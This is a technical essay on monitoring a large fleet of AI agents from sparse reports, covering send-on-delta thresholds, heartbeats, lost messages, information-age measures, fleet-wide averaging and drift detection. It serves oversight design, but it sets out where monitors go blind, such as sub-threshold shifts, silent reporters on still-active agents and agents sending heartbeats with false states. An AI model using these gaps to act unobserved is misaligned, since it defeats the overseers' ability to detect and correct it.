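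Schmitt and Noack also warn that the overseer benefits from a fixed threshold only if its estimator matches the reporting rule. They took a filter designed for random triggering and worked out when it would remain cautious enough with a fixed threshold. For their simulated moving object, the lower limit was about one report every ten steps. The agents in the invented fleet report after only about one decision in 45, so an overseer shouldn't assume that such a filter is safe for them. Schmitt and Noack's alternative is an estimator based on random samples, which can work with any triggering rule but takes more computing.

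### When the agent may have failed

Now suppose that agents can fail. Each agent, or the software that reports for it, fails once per 1,000 hours on average and then stays silent, and there are no heartbeats. The probability that a healthy agent stays silent for at least t hours after a report is

S(t) ≈ (4/π) × e^(−π²t/8)

for silences longer than about half an hour. That gives 0.00267 for five hours and 0.000066 for eight.

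The fleet sends 10,000 reports an hour, so in an average hour about 27 healthy agents reach their fifth silent hour. About 10 agents fail per hour, and nearly all of them also reach five silent hours. Therefore

P(failed after 5 silent hours) ≈ 10 / (10 + 26.7) ≈ 27%.

Only 0.66 healthy agents an hour reach eight silent hours, while the number of failed agents stays at 10:

P(failed after 8 silent hours) ≈ 10 / (10 + 0.66) ≈ 94%.

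The probability passes one half at about 5 hours 48 minutes. By eight hours, a failed agent has typically been down for more than seven hours.

These percentages depend heavily on how volatile the agents' scores are. If the variance of an agent's score grows by 0.5 an hour instead of 1, long silences are far more common among healthy agents, and an agent that has been silent for five hours has only a 3% chance of having failed. An overseer who misjudges the volatility will therefore misestimate the chance that a silent agent has failed.

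An agent that has crashed completely can't do further harm, but if only its reporter has failed, the agent keeps working and its score keeps changing. If every failure is a reporter failure, the variance of the score after five silent hours is about 1.3. An overseer who trusted the link completely would estimate it at 0.19, and one who inferred nothing from the silence would estimate it at 5.

Silence is much stronger evidence when it comes from a group. Suppose 100 agents share a server and together normally send about 17 reports every ten minutes. If they change independently, the chance that all 100 stay silent for ten minutes is less than one in ten million. The overseer can therefore suspect the server or its link long before it has reason to suspect any single agent.

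### When a report gets lost

If 1% of reports get lost, the fleet loses about 100 an hour. Each loss leaves the overseer with the wrong last-reported state for that agent until it next reports, which takes an hour on average. So at any time, the overseer is wrong about roughly 100 of the 10,000 agents.

Under simple send-on-delta, an agent uses the score it has just sent as its new reference, whether or not the report arrived. If the report is lost, the agent's true score can differ from the overseer's figure by up to 2 without triggering another report. For the 100 agents whose reports were lost, the mean squared error is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17, seven times the usual 1/6. Averaged over the fleet, the error rises by only 6%, so an overseer who checks only the average could easily miss the problem.

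Acknowledgements cut the number of wrong states from about 100 to about two. The overseer confirms each report, and the agent keeps comparing its score with the last one the overseer confirmed. If a report gets lost, the score is usually still past the threshold after the next decision, 80 seconds later, so the agent sends another report. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar scheme in a mathematical model of an unreliable link. After a failed transmission, the sender sends a new measurement of the state instead of resending the old one, so even a delayed report is current. The model assumes that acknowledgements arrive instantly and never get lost.

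A lost acknowledgement makes an agent resend a report the overseer already has. ASP, the draft standard by Gosmar and colleagues, handles this by giving every message a unique identifier. If a message arrives twice, the status server ignores the second copy but still confirms it. Each message also has a sequence number, which rises with every message from the same sender. If an old message arrives after a newer one, the server keeps it in its history but does not overwrite the current state.

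Sequence numbers can also reveal lost messages. If message 41 arrives straight after message 39, message 40 is missing. ASP requires only that the numbers increase, so a fleet operator would need to add a rule that they be consecutive. The gap also appears only when a later message arrives, so this method can't detect the loss of an agent's final report before a crash.

When messages can be lost, an estimator can't rule out scores beyond the threshold after a silence, but it can assign them a lower probability. The resulting probabilities no longer follow a bell curve. *Learning Hidden Markov Models for Linear Gaussian Systems* (Zheng, Shi and Shi, 2020) cites proofs that no event-based reporting rule can preserve the bell curve over a link that may drop messages, so the usual filters may be unsuitable. The paper instead uses a hidden Markov model, which divides the possible states into a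 finite number of cells and tracks the probability of each.

After each silent step in the invented fleet, with acknowledgements in place and 1% loss, such an estimator would multiply the probability of each cell outside the threshold by 0.01, the chance that a report got lost. It would then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. In a numerical example, Zheng and colleagues found that their estimator did almost as well as a Kalman filter adapted for missing measurements when reports were frequent, and better when they were sparse. Their method assumes a system that tends to return to a normal range. A random walk doesn't, so the fleet's estimator would have to centre the cells on each new report.

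### Heartbeats and their price

Acknowledgements help a working agent get its reports through, but they don't reveal that an agent has stopped. To detect that, the overseer needs to know when a message is due. Under ASP, each agent declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds when it registers. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies observers. For example, an agent with a 10-second interval last heard from at 17:01:39 becomes unreachable at 17:02:04. Any other message from the agent also counts as a heartbeat, but messages about it from other software don't. An agent that shuts down normally sends a message saying so, and the server then stops checking for heartbeats.

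Heartbeats also make a long silence informative again. If an agent is sending heartbeats but no state reports, its score is probably still within δ of the last one it reported. This inference works only if the software that compares the scores also sends the heartbeats, because a separate program could keep sending them after the comparison had stopped.

This reassurance takes a lot of bandwidth in a large fleet. The table compares heartbeats with waiting for a suspiciously long silence and with requiring a state report at least every four hours. The figures are based on 10 agent failures per hour and don't account for message loss.

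| Method | Extra messages per hour | Silence before an alarm | Failed agents not yet noticed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after a long silence | 0 | 8 hours | 72 |
| State report at least every 4 hours | under 100 | 4 hours | 32 |
| Heartbeat every 300 seconds | 120,000 | 12.5 minutes | 1.7 |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 3,600,000 | 25 seconds | 0.06 |

Requiring a report every four hours is well worthwhile because it more than halves the number of unnoticed failures and adds very few messages. The ten-second interval in ASP's examples would produce 360 times as many messages as the fleet's limit of 10,000 an hour allows.

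Frequent heartbeats also cause more false alarms. ASP's factor of 2.5 tolerates one lost heartbeat, but the server marks an agent unreachable if two in a row are lost. If 1% of heartbeats are lost independently, this happens about once in every 10,000 heartbeats. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, the server would wrongly mark about 12 agents an hour as unreachable with a 300-second interval, slightly more than the number that really fail, and about 360 with a ten-second interval. Most of these alarms would clear at the next heartbeat, and a 1% loss rate would mean a poor connection, since ordinary web connections resend lost packets automatically. Operators can also raise ASP's factor. Waiting for a third missed heartbeat would cut false alarms a hundredfold and delay each real alarm by one interval.

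A heartbeat can carry the agent's state as well as show that the agent is running. ASP's heartbeats include lifecycle and health, so if a report of a change in either is lost, the next heartbeat corrects the record. Heartbeats could also carry a behaviour score, but then there would be little reason to keep send-on-delta. Sending the score every 300 seconds gives a mean squared error of 1/24, a quarter of the error from send-on-delta when it averages one report an hour. An overseer who has the bandwidth for 120,000 heartbeats an hour should therefore put the score in them.

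If heartbeats from every agent would exceed the overseer's bandwidth, relays can collect them locally. Suppose 100 relays each receive frequent heartbeats from 100 nearby agents. Each relay sends the overseer one heartbeat every 300 seconds and passes on any failure it detects. That adds about 1,210 messages an hour instead of 120,000. To stay within the budget, the overseer would have to raise δ from 1 to about 1.07, which increases the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.19. But a failed relay hides 100 agents at once, possibly for 12.5 minutes before the overseer notices. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that fleets of thousands may need a different transport, such as a message broker, which passes messages between programs and can announce that one has disconnected. Their draft doesn't define such a transport.

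### Agents that run without getting anywhere

An agent's heartbeats can continue after its work has stopped, especially if a separate part of the program sends them. ASP therefore recommends sending them from the agent's main work loop and including a progress counter, which the agent increases whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. The server marks the agent as stalled if it has a task under way and the counter stays the same for longer than a period the agent has declared. The mark is removed when the counter rises again. Tasks waiting for human approval or for another agent don't count as under way, because no progress is expected from them.

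The declared period has to suit the agent's work. In the invented fleet, an agent makes a decision every 80 seconds on average, so a 60-second limit would constantly raise false alarms. Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting limits for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, since generating a 3D model can take far longer than writing text.

The counter measures activity rather than useful progress. An agent that repeats the same failing tool call completes a step each time, so its counter keeps rising. ASP's optional maximum duration for a task would catch some of these loops, but an agent could still waste hours before reaching a generous limit.

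When heartbeats stop, the overseer also needs to know whether the agent itself has stopped. ASP lets the server send a single request to an address the agent gave when it registered. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting. This is more urgent than if the agent had stopped, because it may still be acting unobserved. But the request works only if the agent accepts incoming connections, and many agents behind firewalls don't.

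ASP recommends that the server keep displaying an unreachable agent's last known tasks but mark them as stale. This is better than showing them as current, and better than deleting them, since the last task is often the best clue to what went wrong. After a recommended 24 hours of silence, the server may treat the agent as offline and discard its live state. Once an agent is unreachable, the estimator should also let the variance grow by 1 an hour again, because silence no longer implies that the score is within δ. None of these rules would expose an agent that sends regular heartbeats but reports false states.

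### Two measures of age

A stale mark only separates current states from doubtful ones. The age of information gives a number:

age of information = t − U(t),

where t is the present time and U(t) is the time at which the agent generated the newest state the overseer holds. The age keeps growing until a newer state arrives, even if nothing has changed.

Maatouk and colleagues proposed the age of incorrect information because of this weakness. In its simplest form,

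age of incorrect information = (t − V(t)) × 1{X̂(t) ≠ X(t)}.

Here, X(t) is the true state, X̂(t) is the overseer's estimate, and V(t) is the last time the estimate was right. The final factor is 1 while the estimate is wrong and 0 while it is right. The paper's example is an overheating machine. An ordinary error measure applies the same penalty for every minute that the monitor wrongly shows a normal temperature, although the damage gets worse the longer the machine overheats.

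For a continuous score, the formula needs a tolerance, because an estimate is almost never exactly right. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Assaad and Ephremides, 2020) gives a more general version that multiplies a function of time by a function of the error. The function of the error can be zero for errors below a chosen threshold, and δ is a suitable threshold for send-on-delta. The following timeline for a single agent uses this version with δ = 1.

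| Time | Event | Last-reported score | True score | Age of information | Age of incorrect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A report arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00 | The agent is still silent | 0 | 0.4 | 3 hours | 0 |
| 12:10 | A report arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:15 | A hidden instruction changes the agent's behaviour, and the report gets lost | 1 | 4 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 12:25 | The agent is silent | 1 | 4.2 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
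| 13:00 | A report arrives | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who judged information by its age alone would worry at noon, when it is three hours old but good enough, rather than at 12:25, when it is only fifteen minutes old but badly wrong.

Across the fleet, too, the hourly schedule has a lower average age of information than send-on-delta, although its mean squared error is three times as large. The average age is 30 minutes under the hourly schedule. Under send-on-delta it is 50 minutes, because some silences are very long.

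The choice of measure matters only when messages are limited. Maatouk and colleagues showed that with no limit on transmissions, sending at every step minimises both ages and the ordinary error in their model. With a limit, they found in the 2020 paper that the best policy for the age of incorrect information also minimised the ordinary error, but a policy that minimises the ordinary error may not minimise the age of incorrect information. Two policies can leave the monitor wrong equally often, while one of them leaves it wrong for much longer at a stretch.

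The overseer can't calculate the age of incorrect information directly, but it can't exceed the age of information. If every report is accurate when the agent generates it, the overseer's estimate was right when the agent generated its newest report, so the overseer can't have been wrong for longer than that report has existed.

### Experiments with language-model agents

All the results so far come from mathematics or physical systems. Two recent experiments tested how language-model agents cope with damaged or outdated messages. Neither included an overseer monitoring a fleet, so their findings only partly apply here.

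Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately disrupted messages between agents working together on 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work. They dropped, delayed or replayed some messages and removed or altered the content of others. They could tell whether anything had signalled the fault when it happened in 8,335 of the failed runs, and 20.7% of those runs had no such signal.

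| Fault | Failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost on its way to the next agent | 0% |
| Message past its deadline | 0% |

The low figures for lost messages would mislead an overseer. In these teams, another agent was waiting for each message, so a lost message stopped the work. Under send-on-delta, the overseer isn't waiting for any particular report, so it can't tell a lost report from an uneventful hour. The figures are better evidence for heartbeats, which give each agent a deadline it can miss.

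The result for missing content applies more directly. In one run, a message lacked three required pieces of evidence but had a valid format, so the next agent accepted it. A state report without its list of data destinations could get through in the same way, and the overseer might take the gap to mean the agent had sent no data. Software should therefore reject reports with missing fields. The exact percentage may not carry over, because all the teams used one software framework, AutoGen, and some runs with correct final answers were counted as failures for missing evidence.

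Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending messages and removing duplicates fixed 67.9% of them, checking the content fixed the other 32.1%, and no failure was fixed by both. So acknowledgements and sequence numbers alone would leave the overseer open to damaged content. Checking the content helped only if the agents could get an undamaged copy of the evidence. When information travelled along a single path and the fault also affected the replacement messages, none of the 18 runs recovered. An overseer who doubts a report should therefore ask again through a different route.

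The other experiment is relevant to how to present stale states. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had a job to complete on one of two simulated servers. One server started out of service and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds old and still showed it as unavailable. The agents could see the report's age.

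In a controlled version of the test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose the recovered server in a total of 1,152 decisions. This remained true when the instructions reminded agents about the report's timestamps. A 69-word explanation that the server might recover changed the result, but mainly when the report also gave more detail, including a separate observation time for each server. With both, Luna chose the recovered server in 58.3% of decisions and Haiku in 99.3%. With the explanation and a compact report, the figures were 0.7% and 1.4%. In a further test, separate timestamps alone raised the share by 91.7 percentage points for Luna and 70.8 for Haiku.

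If the overseer uses a language model to read last-reported states and decide where to look, a single "last updated" time at the top of the list may not be enough. Each agent's state should have its own timestamp, and the model's instructions should explain how that state could have changed since then.

However, the experiment tested only one direction of error. Ezaki and colleagues' agents relied on an outdated report that something was broken, whereas an outdated report that an agent is healthy is more dangerous for a fleet's overseer. Each agent also had a reason to act, because it had its own job to finish, and only a few rounds to do so. A model reviewing thousands of apparently healthy agents would have less reason to check any one of them, so its operators should test it on outdated reports of good health before relying on it.

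## Estimating the condition of the whole fleet

Some of the overseer's questions are about the whole fleet, such as whether agents are taking more risks than they did last week. Averaging the reports that arrived in the past hour can give a badly wrong answer, because agents whose behaviour changes more also report more.

The mixed fleet from the discussion of thresholds shows how large the error can get. It has 9,000 calm agents with σ = 1 and 1,000 volatile ones with σ = 4, all sharing the threshold δ² = 2.5. Each agent reports σ²/δ² times an hour on average. Suppose the calm agents' scores average 0 and the volatile agents' scores average 5.

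| | Calm agents | Volatile agents | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports per agent per hour | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Reports per hour | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 |
| True average score | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The volatile agents make up a tenth of the fleet but send 64% of the reports. The reports therefore average 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, although the fleet's true average is 0.5.

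The simplest correction is to average the last-reported states of all 10,000 agents, however old they are. Each agent counts once, and the answer is close to 0.5. An overseer who has only a log of the past hour's reports can instead weight each report by 1 divided by the number of reports its agent is expected to send in an hour. A calm agent's report counts 2.5 times and a volatile agent's 0.16 times, which also gives 0.5. Survey statisticians correct for unequal chances of selection in the same way. But if the volatile agents' σ doubles without the overseer knowing, they send four times as many reports as expected, and the weighted average rises to 1.5. The average of the last-reported states stays close to 0.5.

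Reports also make the fleet seem to be changing more than it is, because agents send them only when something changes. In the original fleet with δ = 1, every report shows a change of at least 1, yet the average agent's score is only a third of a point from its last-reported value. Status reports can mislead in the same way. If 100 agents each slip into a degraded state ten times an hour for 30 seconds, they send 2,000 reports an hour, half of them with the status "degraded", but only about eight of the 10,000 agents are degraded at any moment.

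The number of reports is still informative if the overseer knows how many are normal. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of VAERS, the US system that collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Officials look for problems that are reported more often than usual, such as heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine.

Even a correct average can hide a problem, because it doesn't change if half the agents become more reckless and the other half become more cautious by the same amount. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that monitoring based on averages creates false confidence, and treats variance as a signal in its own right. An overseer can estimate the variance of the fleet's scores from the last-reported states, but should add δ²/6 to account for movement since each report.

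### Errors that cancel and errors that add

The δ²/6 is the mean squared error for a single agent, but the overseer also needs to know how the errors are spread across the fleet. Bernhardsson and Åström (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, worked this out for a random walk that a controller resets to zero at a set distance, just as a report resets an agent's error. The probability density of an error x is a triangle:

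f(x) = (δ − |x|) / δ².

Small errors are the most common, and hardly any agents are close to the threshold.

With δ = 1 and independent agents, the errors mostly cancel when the overseer averages them. The standard error of the fleet's average is

√(1/6) / √10,000 ≈ 0.004.

The overseer therefore knows the fleet's average about a hundred times more accurately than it knows any one agent's score.

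This accuracy depends heavily on independence. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n agents is

(1/6n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0.01 between agents raises the standard error from 0.004 to 0.041, so 10,000 agents give about the same accuracy as 100 independent ones. Making the fleet larger would barely improve the estimate. Agents that share a model, a server or a daily peak in workload could easily be this correlated.

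The worst case is a fleet of quiet agents, whose scores stay almost exactly where they were at the last report. If an update to a shared model then shifts every score by 0.9 of a threshold, no agent reports, and with δ = 1 the overseer's average is wrong by 0.9. More agents would not reduce this error, because the individual errors all have the same sign and don't cancel out.

Comparing agents with one another wouldn't reveal this shift either, since none would stand out. Gabel and Schuster's *Communication-efficient Distributed Variance Monitoring and Outlier Detection for Multivariate Time Series* describes a method that makes this kind of comparison, looking for faulty machines in large services by finding those whose performance measures differ from the rest.

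### How wandering agents reveal a common shift

Agents whose scores wander are much better at revealing a common shift, because at any moment some of them are already close to the threshold. If every score suddenly rises by s, with s no greater than δ, the agents within s of the upper threshold cross it. From the triangular distribution, their share of the fleet is

s² / 2δ².

The table gives the result for 10,000 agents with δ = 1.

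| Common shift | Wandering agents pushed over the threshold | Quiet agents pushed over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4,050 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 5,950 | 10,000 |

The fleet normally sends about 167 reports a minute, with a standard deviation of 13, so 50 extra reports in a minute put the count nearly four standard deviations above normal. The signal is clearer if the overseer counts upward and downward reports separately. Upward reports normally number about 83 a minute, with a standard deviation of 9, so 50 extra put their count over five standard deviations above normal. Both signals are slightly weaker in practice because each agent's software compares scores only after a decision, which spreads the extra reports over about 80 seconds. Turning such a count into an alarm is a drift detection problem.

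The number of extra reports is proportional to the square of the shift. A shift of 0.05 pushes only 12 or 13 agents over the threshold, too few to notice in a single minute.

New reports also correct the overseer's average if the agents are wandering. For a small shift, the random-walk equations with δ = 1 give about six minutes to correct half of the error and about 25 minutes to correct nine-tenths of it. If agents reported hourly at evenly spread times, the same corrections would take 30 and 54 minutes.

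Wandering agents can provide a warning about quiet ones that use the same model. If a model update causes a burst of upward reports among the wandering agents, the overseer should suspect that the quiet agents have shifted too. The update may affect the two groups differently, but a few direct checks on quiet agents could show whether they have shifted.

### Bursts of reports

The burst of reports that reveals a large shift can also overload the channel. After a shift of 0.5, the 1,250 extra reports would use up more than seven minutes of the overseer's capacity. If normal traffic already takes the whole budget of 10,000 reports an hour, there is no spare capacity to clear the backlog, and later reports wait seven or eight minutes. Keeping 10% of the budget free lets the backlog clear in about two hours. It takes that long partly because the shift keeps producing extra reports for the next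 hour or so.

A delay of a few minutes may be acceptable, but a channel that drops the reports it has no room for does more harm, because the overseer's records are then wrong for many of the agents that have just changed the most.

The next table compares ordinary send-on-delta with three modified versions that can reduce the burst, reveal a shift in quiet agents, or both. The schemes in the first three rows each average one report per agent per hour when agents wander, while the relays in the last row send only 100 messages an hour in total.

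| Scheme | Response when quiet agents shift by 0.9 | Response when wandering agents shift by 0.5 | Mean squared error for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send-on-delta, δ = 1 | None | 1,250 extra reports at once | 0.17 |
| Staggered thresholds, 0.58 to 1.73 | 2,800 reports at once | 1,250 extra reports at once | 0.24 |
| Random triggering | 450 reports in the first minute | About 140 extra reports in the first minute | 0.29 |
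| 100 relays reporting local averages | 100 messages | 100 messages | No individual scores |

Staggered thresholds give each agent a different δ, here spread evenly over the range. A shift of 0.9 then triggers some of the quiet agents, so the overseer notices it. But staggering does nothing about the burst from wandering agents, whose distances from the threshold already vary. It also increases the error for individual agents by 44%. Staggering only the quiet agents' thresholds makes more sense, because these agents send so few reports that tightening some of their thresholds uses almost no extra bandwidth.

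Random triggering has no fixed threshold below which a shift goes unreported. Quiet agents that have shifted by 0.9 each report after about 20 minutes on average, and even a shift of 0.1 produces about 340 reports an hour from a fleet that would otherwise be silent. Random triggering also smooths the burst of reports from wandering agents, but this makes the burst harder to notice. After a shift of 0.1, wandering agents send only about six extra reports in the first minute, compared with 50 under send-on-delta.

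Local aggregation is the most economical remedy if agents can send their scores to a nearby relay cheaply. Suppose each of 100 relays averages the scores of 100 agents and reports when that average has moved by 0.1. The variance of the average grows by only 0.01 an hour, so each relay reports about once an hour. The errors of the 100 relays again partly cancel, which gives a standard error of

√(0.1² / 6) / √100 ≈ 0.004.

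The relays' averages give an estimate as accurate as averaging the last-reported states of all 10,000 agents, with 100 messages an hour instead of 10,000. A shift shared across the fleet can go undetected only if it is smaller than about 0.1. The overseer still needs individual reports because the averages don't show which agents have changed, but sending the averages as well uses only 1% of the message budget.

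When a burst exceeds the channel's capacity, a priority queue determines which reports the overseer processes first. The queue should start with a random sample, because estimating the shift from the largest changes alone would overestimate it, which is the same selection bias as before. A random sample of three hundred reports would show what share of the burst came from agents on a new model version, to within about six percentage points. The overseer can then process the rest in order of potential harm, skipping any report for which the same agent has already sent a newer one.

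### Counting events across the fleet

Some fleet-wide quantities are totals, such as the number of tool calls or refusals. *The continuous distributed monitoring model* (Cormode, 2013) surveys research on tracking them with few messages. In the basic model, each of k sites sees its own stream of events, and a coordinator must keep an up-to-date estimate of some quantity computed over all the streams combined. For a fleet, the sites are the agents and the coordinator is the overseer.

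Suppose the overseer wants the total n to within a relative error of ε at all times. Under the simplest rule, each agent reports whenever its own count has grown by a factor of 1 + ε. If every count is accurate to within 1%, so is the total. By the time the total reaches N, the number of messages is proportional to

(k / ε) × log N.

Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011), in *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*, explain that no scheme without randomness can do substantially better. They showed that random reporting cuts the number to

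(√k / ε) × log N.

Their rule is simple. After each event, an agent sends its current count with probability p. Because some events have usually happened since its last report, the coordinator adds 1/p − 1 to the last count it received. If it has received none, it uses an estimate of 0. Each estimate is then right on average, with a variance of at most 1/p², so the variance of the total is at most k/p². Setting

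p = √k / (εn)

makes the standard error of the total at most εn.

Suppose the invented fleet has made 10 million tool calls, about 1,000 per agent, and makes another 450,000 an hour. For an error of 1%, each agent following the simple rule reports after about every ten calls, so the fleet sends 45,000 reports an hour. Under random reporting, p = 100 / 100,000 = 0.001, so the fleet sends 450 reports an hour, a hundredth as many.

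The saving comes from random errors partly cancelling across agents. Under the simple rule, the unreported calls could all add up, so each agent's error has to stay within εn/k, or 10 calls. With random errors, each agent's typical error can be εn/√k, or 1,000 calls. The estimate for an individual agent is therefore almost useless. An agent that last reported 400 calls gets an estimate of 1,399, and more than a third of the agents have never reported, so their estimate is 0.

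Small systematic errors add up across the fleet. If every estimate were 1,000 calls too high, the total would be off by 10 million, a hundred times the allowed error. When Huang and colleagues extend the method to counting different types of event, they warn that the obvious formula for agents that haven't reported yet is biased.

The guarantee is also weaker than under the simple rule, because a standard error of 1% means the estimate will sometimes be off by 2% or more. Raising p reduces the error in proportion but requires more reports.

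Random reporting only saves this much if the overseer can also send messages to the agents. Huang and colleagues proved this by comparing two situations. In one, a single agent produces all the events, so the overseer needs its count to within 1%. In the other, every agent produces the same number, so any one count hardly matters. An agent that receives no messages from the overseer can't tell which situation it is in, so it has to report as if its count were the whole total. In their scheme, each agent also reports whenever its count doubles, and the overseer broadcasts the new total whenever the total has roughly doubled. In the example, this adds about 450 reports an hour, so the saving is closer to fiftyfold.

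For rough estimates, a plain random sample of events is simpler and almost as good. Huang and colleagues found that it is close to the best possible method when the number of agents, k, is greater than 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. With 10,000 agents, this applies to any error above 1%. For an error of 5%, about 400 sampled events are enough, so agents could report each event with a small fixed probability and the overseer could scale up the count.

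These results are for totals that only grow. An overseer often cares more about recent events, such as refusals in the past hour, and that count falls when old refusals drop out of the window. The basic method in *Continuous Monitoring of Distributed Data Streams over a Time-based Sliding Window* (2009) therefore has each site report when a count has risen or fallen by a set fraction. Relative accuracy can also be a poor target when the quantity is small. If eight agents are degraded, a 1% error is less than a tenth of an agent, so the overseer would need to hear about every change. *Variability in data streams* (2015) studies the more general problem, in which the coordinator must track an integer as updates arrive at different sites.

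### Splitting a fleet-wide limit into local limits

Often the overseer only needs to know whether a total has passed a limit. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, by Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, describes this problem as one where a coordinator must raise an alert when a distributed sum gets too high. The natural solution is to divide the limit among the relays. If four relays share a limit of 100 external emails an hour, each needs to report only when its own count exceeds 25, because the total can't exceed 100 unless at least one relay's count exceeds 25.

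Equal shares that use up the whole limit cause unnecessary messages. If one relay reports 30 emails and the others are silent, the total could be as high as 30 + 75 = 105, so the coordinator has to ask the others for their counts. With local limits of 20, if one relay reports 25, the total is at most 25 + 60 = 85, and the coordinator doesn't need to ask. The reserve of 20 emails, called slack, reduces follow-up questions, although relays reach their lower limits more often. *Efficient Constraint Monitoring Using Adaptive Thresholds* (2008) reports that schemes with slack can considerably reduce communication. Cormode, Keralapura and Ramimirtham also adapt local limits in *Communication-efficient distributed monitoring of thresholded counts* (2006), which would help when one relay regularly sends most of the emails.

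This approach fails for quantities such as variance, which can't be found by adding up local values. If every agent on one relay has a score of 0 and every agent on another has a score of 10, each relay measures a variance of 0, but the variance across both relays is 25.

Sharfman, Schuster and Keren (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Monitoring Threshold Functions over Distributed Data Streams*, found local limits that work for any function of the sites' average data. Each site stores the last estimate of that average. It adds its own change since its last report to get what the average would be if every site had changed in the same way. The site then checks the function over the ball whose diameter joins these two points, and sends nothing as long as the function stays on one side of its limit throughout the ball. Sharfman and colleagues proved that the balls together always contain the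 true average, so if no site reports, the function can't have crossed its limit. To monitor variance, each agent would supply its score and the square of its score.

With a single number, the ball is the interval between the two points. In an example adapted from the paper, a fleet's average score has to stay between 2 and 8, and the last estimate was 5, so each agent can move by 3 before reporting. Agent A's score falls by 4, which puts it at 1, outside the range. Agent B's score has fallen by 1, which puts it at 4. The coordinator averages the two points to get 2.5, which is within the range. It tells A to add 1.5 to its figure from now on and B to subtract 1.5. The two corrections add up to zero, so the fleet's average doesn't change, and the coordinator doesn't need to contact any other agents.

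In a large fleet, however, local limits can cause constant traffic even when the average is nowhere near its limit, because a single agent drifts much further than the average does. In the invented fleet, an agent takes about D² hours to move a distance D, so with a margin of 3, about 1,100 agents an hour would report crossing their local limits. With a margin of 0.3, the fleet would send 111,000 reports an hour, eleven times the reporting budget. Nearly all of those reports would be false alarms, because the fleet's average typically moves by only 0.01 in an hour. Applying the limits to relays instead of individual agents solves most of the problem. With a margin of 0.3, one hundred relays that each track the average of 100 agents would send about 11 reports an hour in total.

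Traffic also rises when the monitored quantity is close to its limit. Sharfman and colleagues tested their method on about 800,000 news stories, divided between ten simulated sites in most of the experiments. The task was to tell whether a word's score for usefulness in classifying the stories was above a set limit. The version with a coordinator reduced the number of messages by up to a factor of ten compared with sending all the data to the centre, but for some limits it took more. With an error margin of 20%, it took fewer messages at every limit they tried. For the limit of 100 emails, such a margin would mean that the overseer has to be right when the total is below 80 or above 120, but can be wrong in between.

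A report from one site can also set off reports from others. In the version without a coordinator, each new report changes the estimated average for everyone, which can put other sites outside their limits. Sharfman and colleagues found that this version used less communication than sending everything only when it tracked up to about 4,500 words at once. An overseer who sets limits on many behavioural measures could have the same problem. Agents with different habits also need different limits. *Geometric monitoring of heterogeneous streams* (Keren, Sagy and colleagues, 2014) extends the geometric approach to streams that differ from one another.

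All of these methods need a coordinator that covers the whole fleet and links that deliver every report. Many organisations have no such coordinator. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes teams whose monitoring systems each compare their own agents with their own baseline, so every team reports normal operations and no one sees a pattern across the teams. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem a population-scale monitoring gap when the agents belong to different companies, and recommends requiring participants to share incident reports. Those reports would help other companies after a failure, but to detect that their agents had together crossed a shared limit, the companies would have to share routine counts as well.

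## Detecting drift from sparse reports

A burst of reports can reveal a sudden shift, but drift may start too gently to cause one. Suppose an agent's score in the invented fleet starts drifting upward by 0.5 an hour. In one hour, chance typically moves the score by 1 in either direction, which hides the drift. After 100 hours, the drift has added 50, while chance typically accounts for only 10. The overseer therefore has to add up weak evidence over many hours and decide when there is enough to raise an alarm. Requiring less evidence shortens the detection delay (the time between the start of drift and the alarm), but it also shortens the false-alarm interval (the average time between alarms when nothing has changed).

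### Adding up the evidence

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours drift over no drift. It is the logarithm of the observation's probability under drift divided by its probability without drift. In the invented fleet, an agent's hourly change x follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 0 if the agent is healthy and on 0.5 if it is drifting. The ratio is then

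ℓ(x) = 0.5x − 0.125.

A rise of 1 scores 0.375 because it is e^0.375, or about 1.45, times as likely if the agent is drifting as if it is healthy. A fall of 1 scores −0.625. If the observations are independent, their scores add. A healthy agent's total score falls by an average of 0.125 an hour, and a drifting agent's rises by the same amount. This average hourly gain in evidence is μ²/(2σ²) for a drift of μ and a variance of σ² per hour.

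The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

c(k) = max(0, c(k − 1) + ℓ(x(k))).

It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

| Hour | Change in score | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.575 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
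| 5 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 1.025 |

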